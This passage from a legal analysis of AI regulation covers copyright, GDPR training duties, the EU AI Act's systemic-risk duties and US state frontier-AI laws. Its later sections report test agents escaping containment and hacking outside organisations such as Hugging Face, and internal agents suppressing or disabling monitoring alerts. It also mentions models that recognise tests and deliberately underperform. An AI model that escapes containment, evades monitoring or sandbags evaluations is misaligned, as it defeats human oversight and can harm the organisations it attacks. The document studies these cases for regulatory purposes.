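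The music rights society GEMA showed that simple prompts made OpenAI's models produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich regional court concluded that the lyrics had to be in the models' parameters in some form, because they were too long and distinctive to reappear by chance. It held that this was copying, even if the models store only probabilities. It also held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because memorising a song goes beyond analysing it. The judgment was open to appeal.

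The GEMA and Getty rulings apply different statutes, but much of the conflict between them comes from the evidence. GEMA had proof that the models had memorised particular texts, while Getty had no comparable finding about its photographs. A model can plausibly contain a copy of a famous chorus but not of one stock photo among millions, in which case the legal question would depend on measuring what the model has memorised. Models most readily memorise works that appear often in their training data, so a careful developer would remove duplicates before training and then test whether prompts can extract protected works.

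The Court of Justice may not settle this soon, because Szpunar discusses the trained model only in the part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical. His advice concentrates on retrieval, where Gemini fetches a news article while answering a question, which requires no training on the article. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that retrieval can infringe a press publisher's rights if the chatbot gets round a paywall or a block on bots, or if it follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. The example given by Like Company would probably not meet the second condition. Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

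### Personal data and design under the GDPR

A developer that licenses every text it uses may still have legal duties to the people named in those texts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, even if that information is public. Crawling the open web to train a chatbot inevitably collects a great deal of it.

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, is one of the clearest design-stage duties in European law. It binds the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must build data-protection principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, into its methods both when it chooses them and while it uses them. The measures required depend on the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people, and the article sets no fixed threshold for them.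 For a language model, they could mean leaving patient forums out of the training data, removing phone numbers and testing whether the finished model reproduces any personal data that remains.

Article 25 of the GDPR doesn't bind companies merely because they make a product. A recital says only that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection. A developer that publishes its model's weights is therefore responsible under Article 25 for its own training, but usually not for what a hospital later does with the model on the hospital's computers.

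The controller also needs a legal basis. Asking everyone on the web for consent is impossible, so developers rely on legitimate interests, which has a three-step test. They must identify a lawful, specific and real interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't override it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that training can pass this test, depending on the facts. Building a chatbot to help users can be a legitimate interest. At the second step, a regulator should ask whether less personal data, or none, would have been enough. The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and whether the developer let them object.

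A court in Cologne applied these steps in May 2025, when a consumer group tried to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It refused an injunction because Meta had no equally effective alternative, the posts were already public, and users had received notice and could object before training started. The last reason is the weakest, because the posts also describe people without accounts, who would have had no notice from Meta and no particular reason to look for an objection form.

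### Anonymous models and unlawful training

The Board also concluded that the GDPR can still apply to a model after training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data because it holds only statistical relationships between fragments of words, but the Board did not accept this as a general rule. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data through prompts, even by accident. The assessment must cover all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and the developer must keep evidence of its tests.

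The consequences of unlawful training depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same company keeps using it, a regulator has to judge case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company deploys the model, that company must make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it unlawfully, for example by looking for a finding by a regulator or court. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the original breach doesn't make its later use unlawful.

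This last rule rewards a developer less than it seems to for collecting data illegally and cleaning up afterwards, because a regulator can still fine the developer for the collection or order it to erase the dataset or even the model. The proof is also hard to provide. The developer of a small model that only sorts invoices might manage it, but the developer of a large chatbot that can name thousands of private individuals would struggle. The check by deployers is probably the weaker part of the scheme, since most businesses that rent a model can examine only the developer's own documents.

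Italy's case against OpenAI was the main attempt to punish unlawful training. The Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data before identifying a legal basis, as well as for poor transparency, an unreported data breach and the lack of age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The ruling removed Europe's best-known penalty for training a chatbot on personal data, so developers have the European Data Protection Board's opinion but no major fine to indicate the penalty for ignoring it.

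In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. It also proposed a limited exception for sensitive data, such as health details, that remains in a dataset despite efforts to keep it out. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not include these changes, and developers can't rely on them unless Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal. The article on legitimate interests would mostly confirm what the Board already accepts. But the proposal would also give people an unconditional right to object to training, while today a developer can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds.

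### Taking data out again

Copyright and data protection law both rest on the assumption that someone who has used material unlawfully can stop using it. A company can delete a customer's record from a database in seconds, but no single parameter in a language model holds that record. Training spreads the effect of each document over billions of parameters, which also carry the effects of every other document.

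Suppose a chatbot outputs a woman's home address from a leaked document in its training data, and she uses her right to erasure under the GDPR. The quickest remedy is an output filter, which blocks the address within hours. But the filter may miss the address in another spelling or language, and the information remains in the model's weights. If the developer has published those weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

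Retraining a model without a document is the only dependable way to remove that document's influence. This could mean repeating a training run of 10^25 operations or more to remove a single page, and no developer will do that for each request. A developer can delete the page from its dataset and leave it out of the next model, but the person who made the request then waits months, and the old model may stay in service in the meantime.

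Researchers are working on a cheaper method, machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. But a model's behaviour does not reliably show what its weights contain, and researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material with a little further fine-tuning. Unlearning is better than a filter alone, but it cannot prove that the data has been erased.

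The most drastic remedy is to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app that had built facial recognition from its users' pictures, to do this in 2021, and the European Data Protection Board lists deletion among the orders that regulators can make. Corrective orders have to be proportionate, so deletion is a credible threat against a small app but would be far harder to justify for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, over data that makes up a tiny part of the training set. Deletion also fails when the weights have been openly released, because the developer can't delete other people's copies.

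Removing a page is therefore easiest and most reliable before training, but filters at that stage miss things too. Software can find an email address by its format, but it can't easily tell that a paragraph without names describes the only dentist in a village. A copyright filter can exclude a pirate site and still let in the same novel from somebody's personal page. To correct such mistakes later, a developer needs detailed records of what it trained on. But the GDPR prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary, and Article 4 of the copyright directive allows developers to keep mining copies only as long as the mining requires. A log of sources, dates and opt-out signals would satisfy most of these demands without keeping every page, although it won't show an author which sentences the model learned.

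## Safety duties in the European Union

The AI Act's safety duties bind only the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They concern what the finished model can do, whereas copyright and data protection law govern what goes into it.

### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models, normally those above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, four duties:

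- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The extension to August 2027 for older models also covers these duties, so Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) advises companies to check which of their models qualify.

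The article doesn't specify which risks to test for or how much risk is too much. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted over nine months. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues warn that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has to show the AI Office some other adequate way of complying. A harmonised standard would give companies firmer protection than the Code.

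### From the framework to the risk scenarios

Suppose a company wants to release a model in the EU on 1 June 2027. On 15 January it notifies the Commission that the training run will pass the threshold. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document explaining how it assesses and controls systemic risk across its models. Under the Code, it must confirm the framework within four weeks of the notification (by 12 February) and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets out who is responsible for what, which safeguards apply at each level of danger, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level. The company must reassess it every year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks are no longer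 acceptable.

During training, the company runs quick and often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the compute used doubles. The full assessment has to be complete before release, and it starts with identifying risks. An appendix to the chapter names four that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
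- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also list other risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The appendix lists examples such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, environmental damage and threats to democratic processes. The company must consider such risks, but it can drop any it concludes are not systemic risks of this model.

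The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release of July 2026, blurs this distinction by listing threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks. The difference is large in practice. A provider must test its model for help with nerve agents, however harmless the model seems. But if it decides after a proper analysis that discrimination by its chatbot is not a systemic risk, it has no further duty under this chapter to measure that discrimination.

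The company writes scenarios for each risk it keeps. For cyber offence, a scenario might be that a criminal gang with modest skills uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and shuts down several hospitals.

### Analysing a risk

The company then has to find out how likely the scenario is and how bad it would be. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks on hospitals, and tests the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

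A low score on a dangerous task can mean the model lacks the ability, or the testers gave it poor prompts and tools. Under the Code, testers should therefore try as hard as a realistic attacker would. They also have to guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

The Code lets the company express the resulting estimate in numbers or in words, such as "moderate". Suppose the company puts the yearly chance of the hospital scenario at 1–3% and the damage at €500 million to €2 billion. The expected loss is then between €5 million and €60 million a year. This twelvefold range is a weak basis for deciding how much to spend on safeguards, but the AI Office can ask where each figure came from, which makes the estimate much easier to challenge than the word "moderate".

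### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. They have to be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the level the model has reached. For other risks it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The tiers for cyber offence might look like this:

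| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the company has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve hacking exercises for beginners | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Exploit known flaws in outdated software, with human help | Filters on prompts and outputs |
| 3 | Complete half of a set of simulated attacks on well-defended networks, without help | Access for vetted customers only, with constant monitoring |

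The model completes 42% of the simulated attacks, which appears to put it in tier 2. But the Code requires a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, improvements after the test and safeguards that fail. If the company thinks a skilled attacker with better tools could add ten percentage points, it should treat the result as 52% and the model as tier 3. It would then need to define a fourth tier, since there must always be a tier above the model's.

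With a margin of five points, the same model would stay in tier 2 and the company could sell it to anyone. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no figure.

In tier 3, the company has to add the safeguards it promised. Under the Code, these safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and hostile fine-tuning. They must also suit the way the company releases the model. For example, vetting customers can limit misuse while the model stays on the company's servers, but not once the weights are public.

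The company must also decide which potential thieves to protect the model against, including its own employees, and secure it accordingly. This commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. The exemption generally makes sense, because a thief would gain little. It is less convincing for a model that is weaker overall but better at biology, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare such a model with the downloadable one.

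A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Because the rule covers development, an assessment that finds unacceptable risks during training should stop the training.

### Who sets the limit

The company in this example chose the tiers, the 50% line, the margin and the safeguards, then judged its own model against them. The Code regulates how a provider decides what risk is acceptable, but leaves the decision to the provider.

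By contrast, European rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can't choose a looser limit. Aviation authorities can insist on this because engineers have decades of data on how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a language model helps someone attack a hospital, so a figure from the Commission would have been largely guesswork. It would also have become outdated quickly, because a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones can become useless within a year, once every new model passes it. A company can replace its own test much faster than the EU can amend a code.

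The providers' freedom is also limited by a duty to justify their criteria in writing to the AI Office. The Office can compare the frameworks of all the leading companies and ask why one accepts a risk that another doesn't. A company that changes its criteria has to record the change and the reason in a changelog.

The argument against letting providers set their own limits is that they gain the most from generous ones. A company that has spent a billion euros on a training run will find it hard to conclude that a ten-point margin is right if a five-point margin allows a release next month. The AI Office sees the company's reasoning, but to object it has to show that the choice was inappropriate, and the company knows far more about the model. Competition adds to the pressure, because the Code sets no common minimum and a cautious company loses customers to a less cautious one.

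Letting companies set their own limits was probably unavoidable in 2025. It is harder to defend for risks that several companies already test in similar ways. For those risks, the AI Office could use the frameworks it has collected to publish a minimum margin. The chapter's drafters wanted regular revisions, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases.

### The model report and outside evaluators

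Before releasing the model, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the company has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. The report also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. The company must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work.

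The company sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later (22 June in this example). The model doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release, unlike a medicine, which must be licensed first. If officials find a serious gap in the report, the model will therefore probably already be in use. For its most capable models, the company generally has to send an updated report at least every six months.

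The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model before release, with two exceptions. The company doesn't need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early enough and found no one suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a good deal, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin.

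After release, the company has to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that evaluators can see what an attacker could obtain by removing them. The company can't sue evaluators who follow certain rules over their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These are some of the strongest provisions in the chapter, because they let outsiders find errors in the company's own figures.

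### Deadlines after an incident

On 4 October 2027, the company learns that a gang has used its model to break into a hospital group's computers. How soon it must report this depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
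| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The break-in is a serious breach, so the report is due by 9 October. The two-day deadline probably doesn't apply if the hospitals recover within a week, because their disruption would not be irreversible. While the case is unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. It sends a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the case.

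The Code goes further than the Act on cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm, infrastructure failures and breaches of fundamental rights, but doesn't specifically mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a cybersecurity breach with no further consequences.

### What the AI Office can do

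The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now require a provider to hand over documents and information. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing is itself an offence. If the information is inadequate, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, with outside experts if necessary.

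The European Commission can then require the provider to comply with the AI Act. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order mitigation measures. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which could put it out of business. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

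The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue and use its formal powers only when dialogue isn't enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss a company's risk assessments with its staff, as "a first tool of choice". A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* also spoke of a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

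Informal talks between the AI Office and companies are sensible while neither side knows what a good assessment looks like, and a company may admit more in conversation than in a formal reply checked by its lawyers. But the talks are private, so if the AI Office persuades a company to double its safety margin, competitors and the public learn nothing from it.

The preference may also reflect the size of the AI Office's staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 employees were working on AI safety in June 2026. The drafters of the Code had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, helps fill the gap and can alert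 the AI Office to systemic risks.

The July 2026 Digital Omnibus did not change the four duties, but it expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. The Office now enforces the Act's rules on AI systems, as well as models, when the same company provides both. If a company sells a chatbot based on its own model, for instance, the Office supervises both the model and the chatbot. It also supervises AI systems built into the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those that EU institutions use.

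The change prevents 27 countries from reaching different conclusions about one chatbot. It also lets the same officials compare what a company wrote about its model with how the product behaves. However, it adds to the workload of an office that was already understaffed.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The Commission didn't name the companies. A spokesman quoted in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI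 powers* (2026) said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

Thirty is at least twice the number of companies the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk duties, so many recipients were probably ordinary providers answering for their documentation and copyright policies. Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, summarising a report by the news site Euractiv, says the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what access they give outside evaluators. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out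 of.

That question had become urgent because, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had reached the internet and broken into outside organisations' systems. The Commission began with talks, which were under way with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

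The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests after a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the companies had to describe every time a model breached containment and say whether the EU was affected. They also had to explain how they had since changed their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

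On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Several lawyers doubt this because the incidents involving such agents happened during tests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had already listed the Act's relevance during development as one of its unclear points in April 2025, before the incidents.

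Lawyers who think the EU AI Act exempts internal testing can rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before release. Recital 25 covers product-oriented research too, so the Commission can't defeat this argument by showing that the companies were working on commercial products. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, an unreleased prototype isn't a general-purpose model, so its developer can't breach Article 55 by testing it badly.

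The opposing argument is that the duty begins before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess the systemic risks that a model's development could create, as well as those that come from its release and use, and the word "development" would add very little if the duty began only at release. Recital 114 refers to measures along the entire lifecycle of a model. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training has finished, so at least one of the Act's rules applies to models that are not yet on the market.

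The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. A test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation doesn't fit that definition well, even if the agent breaks into a real company.

The Code is more favourable to the Commission, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should manage risks during development, before a model is on the market. However, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. A voluntary code can't bring an activity within the Act if Article 2(8) excludes it.

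Pistillo's argument about internal use provides another possible basis for applying the Act. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues that the Act can apply once people in the EU use an internal system's output, even if the system runs abroad. On that basis, the Act might cover an American laboratory whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased coding assistant. The argument is weaker for a security test, since nobody was using the agent's output for ordinary work.

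The two sets of provisions are compatible if the duty to assess risks from development applies only to companies that release the model. Before release, they could run tests without supervision under the Act. On release, they would have to show that they had assessed all the risks, including any that appeared during those tests. This reading gives the word "development" a legal effect and leaves Article 2(8) intact. But it would also let a company keep its most dangerous model unreleased indefinitely with no duties to the AI Office for that model, unless the company's internal use counted as placing it on the market.

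According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion in Article 2(8) is a direct obstacle to that theory. The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on models already on the market. The exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, so it wouldn't cover later tests of the same model. An unreleased model's escape from a test environment is also evidence about similar models that customers are already using. The Code lists serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" as grounds for updating a Model Report. The Commission could therefore ask whether each company reassessed its released models after the summer, without having to prove that the tests fell under the Act. Its question about what the companies have changed since then fits this approach.

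An investigation might still not settle whether the Act requires more secure test environments. Under the Act, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the case. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to build such environments, no court would have to decide the question.

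## Safety duties in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI safety. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 President Trump still opposed one and Congress was at an impasse. The binding safety duties on developers therefore come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026.

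All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but none bans the release of a model that is too dangerous. California nearly adopted such a ban in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the ban on unreasonable risk

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered the models that were most expensive to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that fully followed its own protocol could still have broken the law if the protocol was too lax.

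The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objections concerned the bill's coverage more than its ban. He said it selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

A more direct objection to the ban is that nobody knows before release how much risk is unreasonable. A developer would have had to guess, and a court might have judged that guess years later with hindsight. But negligence law already puts companies in that position after an accident. SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general raise the question of unreasonable risk earlier.

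### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of the new law. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, industry lobbying weakened SB 53 too, and the bill lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight.

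A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages one user to commit suicide.

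When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of these risks, gives the results and states how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

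SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test or limit. Suppose a company's framework bars general release of any model that completes at least half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The company can release a model that completes 42%, even if most outside experts would have set the limit at 30%. If it releases a model that completes 55%, it breaks the law. But it could first raise its limit to 60%, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that the model was too dangerous at any of these figures.

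This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at 50%. The EU's Code of Practice partly avoids the problem by requiring measurable tiers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that in California, the level of detail is still an open question of implementation.

They defend the general approach, though. If legislators act too early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, they leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while government bodies check what the companies say about those precautions, which should produce evidence for better laws. This is a good argument for a first statute, but it depends on how well the checking works. The law supports the checking by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic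 risk and by protecting employees who report dangers.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation can cost it at most 0.2% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU.

### Incidents that SB 53 misses

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

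In July 2026 OpenAI's escaped test agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Wiener calls this gap a mistake. Under the law, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage from the attack was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

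A fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This conduct is much closer to the statute's wording, but the state would still have to prove both the deception and the higher risk.

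### Enforcement in California

The Midas Project, a watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The watchdog replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. In September the watchdog alleged that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

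No developer appears to have been penalized under SB 53 so far. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it used older laws. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped and broke its internal policies, while assuring the public that testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

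According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each incident were one violation, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. The court orders the state wants are more relevant to design, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Public nuisance law allows such orders even if OpenAI hasn't breached a published plan, so a win for California would come closer to SB 1047 than anything in SB 53 does.

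### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own release ban in June 2025 in the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the text with California's and dropped the ban.

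| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the developer publishes | A redacted safety protocol | A framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
| What it assesses before release | Whether the model could cause or enable critical harm | Catastrophic risk, against its own thresholds | Much the same as in California |
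| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the shorter deadline is one of the clearest remaining differences between the two state laws. The penalties are much lower than in the original act, which allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

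A less conspicuous but possibly more important difference is that New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, and the department has broad power to make rules. If companies write frameworks with little substance, New York may therefore be able to demand more detail without new legislation. The department has experience supervising banks and insurers, which, like AI developers, know more about their own risks than officials do.

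Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own framework. Such an audit would catch the company that released its model at 55% against a published limit of 50%, but not one whose limit was far too high to begin with. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during months of negotiations with heavy industry involvement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

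### Companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots are much narrower, but they prescribe product features. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts customer-service bots and most video-game characters. Its duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to people in California. A company that runs a companion app on its own model is both developer and operator.

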